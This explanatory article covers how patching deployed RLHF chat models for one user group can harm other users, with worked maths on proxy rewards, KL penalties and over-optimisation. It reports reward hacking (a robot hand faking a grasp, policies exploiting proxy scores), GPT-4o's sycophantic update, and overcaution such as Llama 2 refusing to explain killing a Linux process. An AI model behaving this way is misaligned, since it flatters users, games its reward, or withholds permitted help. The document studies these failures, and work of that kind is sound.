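# Patching deployed RLHF models for one group of users: proxy objectives, side effects on other users, and monitoring

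## How a deployed chat model is trained, updated and patched

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Companies that run chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use it before release, and again afterwards to make corrections. Because the same model serves everyone, a correction meant for some users can change the responses others get. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described such a case in October 2025. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this "made it less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). His summary does not show how many users were affected or how much.

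A patch is a change to a deployed model or its instructions that aims to correct a known failure. A side effect is a change in the model's behaviour for users or requests the patch was not meant for. Side effects can be harmless or even welcome, but the one in Altman's case was harmful and unwelcome.

### The training pipeline

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned from a vast amount of web text to predict what comes next. A base model does not reliably answer questions. If a user asks for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Lambert (2026) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why developers begin with supervised fine-tuning. In this step, developers collect requests together with good responses, written by people or by existing models, and train the network to reproduce the responses.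 The resulting model behaves like an assistant, but it has only learned to imitate, and nothing at this stage ranks one acceptable answer above another.

Human comparisons supply that information. The model writes two responses to the same request and a rater picks the better one, which is usually easier than writing a good response. The raters are not a sample of the users. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI had reported a pool in which roughly half the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34, and that OpenAI had selected raters for agreement with its own researchers.

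No company can put every response that training generates in front of a rater. So the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would pick. It takes in a request and a response and returns a single number. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical treatment of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

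Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to response y. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula has no term for the rater, so the reward model gives each response one score even if two raters want opposite things from the same request.

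Then comes the reinforcement learning itself. The chat model receives a request and writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model's weights (its internal numbers) so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less. The quantity that this procedure tries to make as large as possible is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

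π is the model in training, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to request x. π₀ is the reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, though developers sometimes use a later checkpoint. E is the average over requests x from the training set and, in the reward term, also over responses y that the model writes. β is a number that the developer sets.

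KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is estimated by sampling responses from the new model, taking the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and under the reference, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and large if the new model often writes things that the reference would almost never write. A high β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a low β leaves it freer to pursue reward. Developers limit this divergence because the reward is only a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want for users, and training a model too hard on it makes the answers worse even as their scores improve.

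Training now uses much more data than it used to. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose method ChatGPT adopted, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and, by Lambert's count, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The leading commercial models now go through many rounds of this kind of training.

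### Whose requests count

The averages in the objective are over users' requests. The user distribution is the mix of users and requests that a deployed model handles, including the share of each kind. A user group is any part of that mix that a developer can measure separately, based on who the users are, what they ask or which setting they chose. Examples include teenagers, people who ask about medication and people who have switched on a particular tone.

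In training, the developer's set of requests stands in for the user distribution. Sort those requests into groups so that each falls into exactly one, and the average turns into a weighted sum:

J(π) = w₁ · J₁(π) + w₂ · J₂(π) + … + wₙ · Jₙ(π)

The weight w₁ is the first group's share of the training requests, and J₁ is the expected reward minus the drift penalty on that group's requests alone. The weights add up to one. Splitting an average by group in this way requires no assumptions about the model.

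But these are shares of the training set, and the shares in real traffic may differ. Casper and colleagues write that developers should ideally collect feedback on a mix of conversations close to what the model meets in deployment, with extra weight on cases that the reward model finds hard. They add that in practice the conversations are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution. They are describing the data used to train the reward model, but the same applies to the requests used in reinforcement learning, since the developer picks those too. A developer patching a model can also deliberately widen the gap between training data and real traffic, because one obvious way to correct a failure in a small group is to train on more of that group's requests.

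Suppose a patch raises the average reward by 2 points for one group and lowers it by 0.1 for everyone else, ignoring the drift penalty. If the group makes up 20% of the training requests but only 1% of real traffic, the overall average changes by 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32 in training, but by 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.079 in real traffic. A developer may still reasonably accept a slight loss for everyone else if the small group faces serious harm, and Altman defended ChatGPT's restrictions by citing the seriousness of the issue. But a developer who watches only the training reward will not see the loss. A group with no requests in the training set has a weight of zero, so neither the reward nor the drift penalty measures how the patch affects it.

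In theory, the weight given to each group should not matter. Lambert derives the best attainable solution to the objective, which takes the reference model's probabilities for each request, multiplies each by e^(r(x, y)/β), and rescales them to sum to one. No group's share appears in that solution, so a model that could learn each request separately would not have to trade one group's results against another's. Real models use the same parameters for every request, so an update computed on one group's requests can change the answers that other groups get. The size of this effect varies a lot. In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone left the model's other abilities largely intact, which Lambert takes as a sign that the method can be surgical.

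### How a product update comes together

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is the fullest public description of how a company assembles an update. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in the year since its launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, meaning supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as described above.

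The reward in that account is a mixture. OpenAI combines signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful, whether they are safe, whether they follow the company's written rules and whether users like them, and it gives each signal a relative weight. The simplest way to write this is

r(x, y) = a₁ · r₁(x, y) + a₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + aₘ · rₘ(x, y)

where each r with a number is one signal and each a is its weight. So the objective contains two sets of weights, one over user groups and one over signals. Raising the weight of one signal makes the others count for relatively less, and unless the developer restricts the change to certain requests, it does so for every group at once.

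An update also bundles many small adjustments to the training process. OpenAI often tests these independently, combines them into a single model, and evaluates that model before launch. The independent tests cannot show how the adjustments interact. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Anyone evaluating a patch should therefore check what else changed in the same release.

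### AI graders and written rules

Human raters now share the work with AI graders (language models that compare or score responses), partly because AI graders are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgement by a capable AI model costs less than a cent.

Graders need criteria, and developers increasingly write them down. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, established this practice in 2022 with constitutional AI, which uses a list of principles in two stages. First, a model criticises and revises its own responses using a principle, and the revised responses are used for supervised fine-tuning. Then a model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and those choices train a reward model much as human choices would. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, which *Anthropic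 Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) described as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. According to Anthropic, Claude uses that document to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 as guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. A more recent tool is the rubric, a checklist for one particular request. In Lambert's example, a user requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a grader can check almost mechanically.

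Written rules do not remove the gap between what a developer wants and what training rewards. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise and a lot of bias. A tired human rater makes scattered errors that partly cancel out, but an AI grader that misapplies a rule is likely to do so the same way thousands of times, and training then teaches the model that error. Models also do not fully follow the rules their developers write. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT‑4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT‑5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT‑5.4 Thinking 87%.

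### Where a patch can go

A developer can patch a deployed chat model by changing its training data, its reward signals, its instructions, or the routing that decides which model answers. OpenAI used the first three when its models, beginning with GPT‑5.1, put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, a setting that accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. The company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT‑5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

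New or filtered data changes the examples that the model imitates, the comparisons used to learn r, or the group weights w. Adding, removing or reweighting a reward signal changes r directly. Both kinds of change require further training, which produces new model weights for everyone the model serves.

Adding an instruction does not change the model's weights. The instruction usually goes in the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation, so in effect it lengthens x. Developers can add or remove an instruction quickly, but it applies to every conversation that uses the prompt, including the many that never had the problem.

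With routing, the developer sends certain conversations to a different model and leaves the original unchanged for the rest. The developer needs a way to recognise which conversations to send, and the side effects fall on users whom the router selects by mistake.

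## Why a reward that works for one group of users can mislead for others

John Schulman's *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, described a proxy objective as a "locally-valid approximation" of the true objective, which is what the developer really wants. The approximation holds near the cases it was built for but is not guaranteed to hold further away. Schulman treated RLHF as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what a developer wants and what it gets. A patch trained on one group's conversations seems to fit this account well, since the approximation may be valid for that group but the developer then relies on it for everyone. Other mechanisms produce similar side effects but need different fixes.

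### The chain from users to the model

The reward is meant to reflect what users need, but it comes from raters who stand in for them. According to Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, Lambert's report on a talk he attended, developers' central assumption is that the rewards labellers give in a controlled setting mirror what later users want. Raters can also misjudge what they see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

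The reward model then has to reproduce the raters' judgements from a limited set of comparisons, and it does so imperfectly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models' accuracy on comparisons held back from training usually peaks at 60 to 75%. A reward model can also pick up any feature that tends to accompany the preferred answers. If the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even when the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues give this example and report seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

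Reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained, called the policy, towards responses that score well, some of which will be unlike any the raters compared. Lambert and Calandra cite a talk by Schulman for a list of symptoms in ChatGPT, namely verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging. They interpret these as signs that the reward model scores unhelpful phrases too highly, so training leads the policy to use them more.

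The main risk in a patch built on one group's conversations is in how the reward model learns from the raters' comparisons. The raters may have judged every comparison correctly for that group, but the comparisons contain no evidence about other users, and the reward model still scores those users' conversations. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls this an error of scope, meaning that the proxy covers too small a domain. Its example is a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

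### An invented example: the reassuring phrase

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a chat model serves two groups. Group A is people who write while anxious, who make up 5% of conversations, and group B is everyone else. The developer considers opening answers with a reassuring phrase. On some scale of benefit, the phrase is worth +1 to a user in A and −0.2 to a user in B, who finds it slightly tiresome. Raters have compared responses only in A's conversations, where they rightly prefer the phrase, so the reward model scores it at +1 for both groups.

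If the model uses the phrase in every conversation, the proxy shows an average gain of 1. The true average effect is

0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.05 − 0.19 = −0.14

The small annoyance outweighs the large benefit because the annoyance occurs in nineteen out of twenty conversations. With these values, blanket use is a net benefit only if A makes up more than a sixth of conversations.

Now suppose the model uses the phrase only when it detects a user from A. It finds 90% of A and wrongly flags 5% of B:

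0.05 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.045 − 0.0095 = +0.0355

The patch now does good on average, even though slightly more than half the people who get the phrase belong to B.

How accurate does the detection have to be? Write p for A's share of conversations, h for the fraction of A that the model finds, g for the gain in each A conversation and c for the cost in each B conversation. The patch breaks even when the false-alarm rate, the fraction of B that the model wrongly flags, equals

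f = (p × h × g) / ((1 − p) × c)

With the numbers above, the break-even false-alarm rate is 0.045 / 0.19, or 23.7%, well above the detector's 5%. If A makes up only 0.1% of conversations, the break-even rate drops to 0.0009 / 0.1998, or about 0.45%. The same detector would then make the patch harmful, with a net effect of about −0.009 per conversation, and fewer than 2% of the people who get the phrase would belong to A. The 0.1% share is more realistic for acute distress in ChatGPT's traffic.

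Giving an anxious user's benefit twice the weight doubles g and therefore the break-even rate. The rate still depends on p, so detection has to be better for a rarer group.

### Over-optimisation curves

In the example, the proxy is wrong about B from the start, but a proxy can also be right at first and go wrong as training continues. According to Interconnects, Schulman's talk defined over-optimisation as the case where optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975.

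Gao, Schulman and a colleague at OpenAI had measured the effect the year before. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the true objective with the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

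They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed these curves:

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

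The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how much optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score kept rising past both peaks, so a developer who saw only that score would have had no reason to stop. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

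Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did barely better than chance. This threshold could matter for a patch aimed at a small group, whose conversations may supply few comparisons. However, a developer who adds those comparisons to an existing reward model builds on its earlier training.

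Gao and colleagues separate two ways a proxy reward can mislead. The first is noise. A response with a very high proxy score probably owes part of that score to a lucky error, so the true gain is smaller than predicted. If the noise is normally distributed, independent of quality and as variable as quality itself, half the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind never makes the true score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second way, in which the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the comparisons, as in the example of answer length. A patch built on A's conversations has this second problem as soon as the reward model scores B's.

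Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning helps. If a developer does this k times, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. But the new comparisons need to include some from B, because more rounds from A alone would still contain nothing about B.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not capture the gap between what raters choose and what users need, because its gold model is also a reward model. The experiment also has no user groups. It shows that optimising a learned reward too far can lower the gold model's score, but not how often this happens in a product or which users it harms.

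Training without a separate reward model does not avoid this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the chat model directly on comparisons. The formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT‑4's preferences in place of the gold score, and correcting for answer length did not remove the downturn.

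Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added what the 2022 study had left vague, the role of the amount of data. They derive that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further movement has no data behind it and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for about 95 to 99% of the variation, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did equally well. Taken at face value, it means that five hundred times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40%. It also means that a small set of patch data justifies only a small movement of the model. Their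 tests selected among responses that a fixed model had already written, so human preferences and actual policy training remain to be tried.

### Whether the true objective has to fall

The harm these curves show under strong optimisation may not occur with every proxy, because theory predicts it only under certain conditions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model in which resources are limited and the proxy leaves out some of the features that matter. These features can be the well-being of different people. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources used for an omitted feature could be used for one that the proxy counts.

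Whether this leaves things worse than before depends on where they started. One of Neth's examples has two features, x and y, which cannot fall below zero and which available resources limit to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. We can treat x as the welfare of group A and y as the welfare of group B. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both groups started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so the average improves even though B has lost everything.

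The theorem is about the long run, but a patch is a limited amount of training. The theorem also assumes that gains for one group eventually make the other worse off. This assumption needs checking for a patch, because a chat model that can tell the groups apart could reassure group A without changing its responses to group B.

Experimental results are also mixed. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and insulin dosing. Five of them led to a drop in the true reward. One of these five was an error of scope, because the proxy measured traffic speed only near a motorway merge.

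Papers from 2026 differ on how well theory can predict whether optimising a proxy reward will do harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its own setting, that maximising a misspecified reward leads to disaster when the agent is sufficiently capable, but also that a less capable agent can do better with such a reward than without one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always hurts, and asks developers to validate a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly write in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that stronger optimisation may expose a proxy's errors or may improve the target, and that the direction "must be estimated rather than assumed".

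This seems the right attitude to a patch, but it requires extra measurement. Ulurmak and Kurban require a measure of the target that does not reuse the proxy's test items, judges or reward model, since shared errors would make the two agree. They also want repeated measurements, because noise in the target may cause a disagreement. They would count it as evidence against over-optimisation if stronger optimisation improved both the proxy and the independent measure across repeated runs and changes in the data.

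*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation stays near 1 for a healthy reward and drifts towards 0 or below for a failing one. However, it describes only the conversations used to compute it. In the invented example, someone who computed it on A's conversations would find perfect agreement, while B's answers got worse.

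### What the KL penalty does and does not guarantee

The standard protection against this is the KL penalty, the term in the RLHF objective that penalizes drift from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training but that the proxy becomes unreliable later, which makes limiting drift attractive. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

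In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in theory what happens to the true value V when a developer maximises a proxy reward U under a KL penalty. They defined U = V + X, where X is the error. The result depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay.

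When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the penalty does not guarantee that a higher reward brings higher true value. A policy can behave almost exactly like the reference model but very rarely produce a response whose reward is far too high. These responses can raise the average reward without limit while adding almost nothing to the divergence, because the reference model already produces extreme cases occasionally and the policy only has to make them slightly more common. The true value stays where it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It is one way to score well under the penalty, but they do not claim that training would usually find it.

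If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the best policy's true value is guaranteed to grow without limit as the developer loosens the penalty. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. They add that the errors are probably not independent of the true value in practice.

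In the example of the reassuring phrase, the proxy's error is not independent of the true value. The error is 0 in A's conversations and 1.2 in B's, and it is largest where the true value is lowest. The errors are bounded, so heavy tails are not the problem, but the guarantee does not apply without independence. We therefore have to calculate the outcome for this case.

Suppose the reference model uses the phrase in 10% of its answers to either group. The optimal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a response feature with an extra reward of 1 by e^(1/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. The phrase then appears in 45% of answers at β = 0.5 and in 94% at β = 0.2. The rates are the same for A and B because the proxy scores are the same. The true effect is −0.14 times the increase in use, or about −0.05 at β = 0.5 and −0.12 at β = 0.2. A stronger penalty makes the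 loss smaller, but no setting of β turns it into a gain. Stopping early would help only if the phrase became more common in A's conversations before it did in B's.

The KL divergence from the original model would not look alarming either. Raising a behaviour from 10% of answers to all of them takes about 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), compared with about 6 for best-of-1,000 sampling in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

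### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra describe a related problem called objective mismatch. RLHF involves training a reward model, training a policy and evaluating the result, but no equation links these stages. Developers assume that a rising reward means an improving model, that a reward model which predicts preferences well is also safe to optimise, and that their evaluations cover what people will do with the product. Each assumption can fail even when the metrics for the other stages look good. The term comes from earlier work on model-based reinforcement learning, where researchers noticed that the most accurate model of an environment does not always lead to the best control of it.

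Suppose the developer in the invented example evaluates the patch by testing the reassuring phrase on new conversations from group A. The reward model predicts A's preferences accurately, the reward rises, and the test confirms the benefit. These results agree because they all come from the same 5% of conversations, so they don't show how the phrase affects other users.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that argues from other people's findings, so it gives no estimate of how often mismatch explains a failure. The idea is also very broad, because almost any disappointing result of RLHF involves a mismatch between some pair of stages. A developer can use it to decide where to look, but it is little help in choosing between specific causes.

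### Rival causes and what they predict

A patch can harm other users even if its reward is accurate for everyone.

The groups may really want different things, in which case a reward model that gives each response a single score must fail one group or compromise between them. Ulurmak and Kurban list compressing varied preferences in this way as a possible source of proxy error. Groups A and B disagree about the reassuring phrase, but if it is clear from users' messages who is anxious, a reward model trained on comparisons from both groups could score the phrase correctly for each. The conflict is harder to resolve when the two groups' conversations look alike. Studies of raters have found real differences of opinion between groups.

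The patch could also affect B by transfer, through the weights that all users share. The reward model might rate the phrase correctly in B's conversations but have no influence there because training included no requests from B. OpenAI's goblin metaphors, which spread beyond the "Nerdy" setting, may be an example.

Further training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the patch. Lambert and Calandra note that reinforcement learning can lower performance on tasks that its data leave out. For example, a model trained to reassure people might get worse at arithmetic.

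Finally, the model may apply a behaviour that suits some users to others it doesn't suit. For example, Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, refused to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, as if the request were a threat of violence. The break-even calculation applies directly to this kind of error.

These mechanisms lead to different predictions. The predictions below are inferences from how each mechanism works, and none of the studies above tested them side by side on a single patch.

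| Cause | What a developer should find | What should reduce the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy stretched beyond its group | The reward model scores the patched answers highly in B's conversations, and raters from B score them low | Comparisons from B |
| Real disagreement | Raters from A and B reach opposite verdicts on the same answer to the same request, however many there are | A way to tell the groups apart, such as a setting that users choose |
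| Transfer through shared weights | The patched behaviour appears in B's conversations although the reward model scores it low there | Requests from B in the reinforcement learning |
| Forgetting | B's answers get worse in ways unrelated to the patch, and more so with longer training | Earlier training data mixed in with the patch data |
| Wrong identification | The harm is concentrated in those of B's conversations that resemble A's | More accurate detection |

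A developer can start by scoring patched answers from B's conversations with both the reward model and independent raters from B. A high reward with a low human rating suggests that the proxy is the cause. If both scores are low, the reward model was right and the behaviour came from transfer, forgetting or a mistaken detection. Comparing versions of the product will not identify the cause, because an update usually bundles many changes. Ulurmak and Kurban reserve causal language for studies that vary one intervention and hold the base model, the data and the evaluation as constant as they can. For a patch, this could mean training it twice from the same starting point, with and without preference comparisons from B.

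Several causes may act together, in which case the order of repairs matters. Suppose the reassuring phrase spread to B through shared weights, and the reward model also scores it too highly there. Adding B's requests to the training is the way to fix the transfer, but the developer has to correct the reward first. Otherwise, those requests would teach the model to use the phrase with B even more.

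## Finding which users the model fails, and whether they want something different

Before changing a model, a developer has to find out which users it fails and what they wanted instead. A single quality score for the whole product shows neither, and it can improve while one group's results get worse.

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a developer sorts conversations into three groups and measures how often the model gives a satisfactory answer before and after an update. The figures are invented.

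| Group | Share of conversations | Satisfactory before | Satisfactory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Medium | 8% | 85% | 85% |
| Small | 2% | 50% | 30% |
| Traffic-weighted average | | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Group-weighted average | | 75.7% | 69.3% |

The traffic-weighted (micro) average counts every conversation equally, and the group-weighted (macro) average counts every group equally. After the update, the small group gets a satisfactory answer in 30% of conversations, down from 50%, yet the traffic-weighted average rises by half a point.

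The group-weighted average shows this loss, but it depends on how the developer draws the groups. Splitting the large group into two halves with identical results would raise the "before" figure from 75.7% to 79.8% without changing any user's results. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing disagreement, give the same warning about combining viewpoints with equal weights.

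They also construct a case in which the model looks perfect on average but is wrong about every group. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes and in the other 20%, but the model attributes 20% to the first and 80% to the second. The overall rate is 50% for both the people and the model, although the model is 60 points off for each group. Weighting the groups equally doesn't help here, because the developer has averaged the answers before measuring the error. The developer has to measure and examine each group's error separately before averaging anything.

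Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found that a model fitted the preferences of some small groups less well than average in real data. They trained Llama‑3.2‑1B, a small open model, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, on comparisons from PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections that record facts about the raters. For each held-out comparison they computed a preference margin, which is how much more probable (on a log scale) the model makes the response the rater preferred than the other response. In both collections, the education groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have margins below both the traffic-weighted and group-weighted averages. Each test sample held only 425 comparisons, so the figures for the smallest groups are probably rough.

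MixDPO is one of several training methods meant to protect such groups. Standard DPO treats every choice as equally decisive, whereas MixDPO learns a distribution of preference strengths. On PRISM, no demographic group had a lower margin with MixDPO than with standard DPO. But on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, one version lowered the model's win rate, as scored by an automatic judge, from 69% to 58%. MixDPO also assumes that raters share one notion of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, so it can't represent two groups that want opposite things.

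### A misjudging reward or a real conflict

A model can serve a group badly because the reward inaccurately measures what its members want, or because they want something that other users do not. Comparisons from the group can correct an inaccurate reward, but when preferences really conflict, they only move the model toward that group's preferences and away from those of other users.

Reward models often misjudge responses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined an open reward model before and after its training on the same Anthropic data, which contains 160,800 pairs of responses. The model's ranking matched the human rater's on 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. The 26% it misranked after training included pairs it had ranked correctly before, which made up 8% of all pairs.

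The reward model may not be the cause of all these errors. Revel and colleagues also had GPT‑4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that it got wrong both times. They conclude that ambiguous labels are partly responsible. Some raters may also have consistently wanted something different. According to Imai and colleagues, about 115 people rated this data, and the public release does not show who judged which pair, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

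A developer who knows who the raters are can show the same pairs of responses to people inside and outside the group. If the two sets of raters prefer opposite responses, their preferences conflict. If raters within the group disagree with each other, the group may include people who want different things, or the question may be hard, as it was for the clinicians who disagreed about which responses to users in distress were good.

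### How one score merges two groups

Ordinary reward modelling makes conflicting preferences hard to see afterwards. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood, or the day of the week.

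Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for, say, 80% of students but badly hurts the rest, who need the grant to afford college.

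They prove that when context is hidden, the standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. With p(a, b) for the share of raters who prefer response a to response b, and n responses in all, the Borda count is

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ p(a, b)

where the sum runs over all the responses b. With only two responses, the one that the majority prefers wins. With three, the result can be stranger.

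A writer might ask for comments on a short story, and the model could respond with blunt criticism, criticism with encouragement, or praise alone. Experienced writers, who make up 60% of the raters, rank the responses in that order. Beginners, the other 40%, prefer criticism with encouragement, then praise alone, then blunt criticism. Nothing in the request shows which kind of writer sent it. The table gives the share of raters who would choose each row's response over each column's. Its averages exclude each response's comparison with itself, but leaving these out does not affect the order.

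| | Blunt | Encouraging | Praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Criticism with encouragement | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Praise alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Blunt criticism beats both encouraging criticism and praise head to head, but encouraging criticism has the higher Borda count. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 1.55 for encouraging criticism, 1.24 for blunt criticism and 0 for praise. These scores predict that 58% of raters would pick encouraging criticism over blunt criticism, but 40% actually do.

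If the developer had left out praise, blunt criticism would have won by 60 to 40. Including praise, which no rater likes best, therefore changes which of the other two responses wins. With all three responses included, blunt criticism wins once experienced writers make up more than two-thirds of the raters, and beginners then get the response they like least. Collecting more comparisons from either group changes which response everyone gets, but it cannot give each group what it wants.

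Whether encouraging criticism is a bad outcome depends on how much each group cares, which the comparisons do not record. Suppose experienced writers value blunt criticism at 10 and encouraging criticism at 9, while beginners value them at 0 and 10. The average benefit is then 6 for blunt criticism and 9.4 for encouraging criticism, so the reward model picked the better response. But if experienced writers value them at 10 and 2, and beginners at 9 and 10, the averages are 9.6 and 5.2, and the reward model picked the worse one. Every rater makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the response with the highest average benefit. They do not claim that the highest average is always the right goal, since it can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences.

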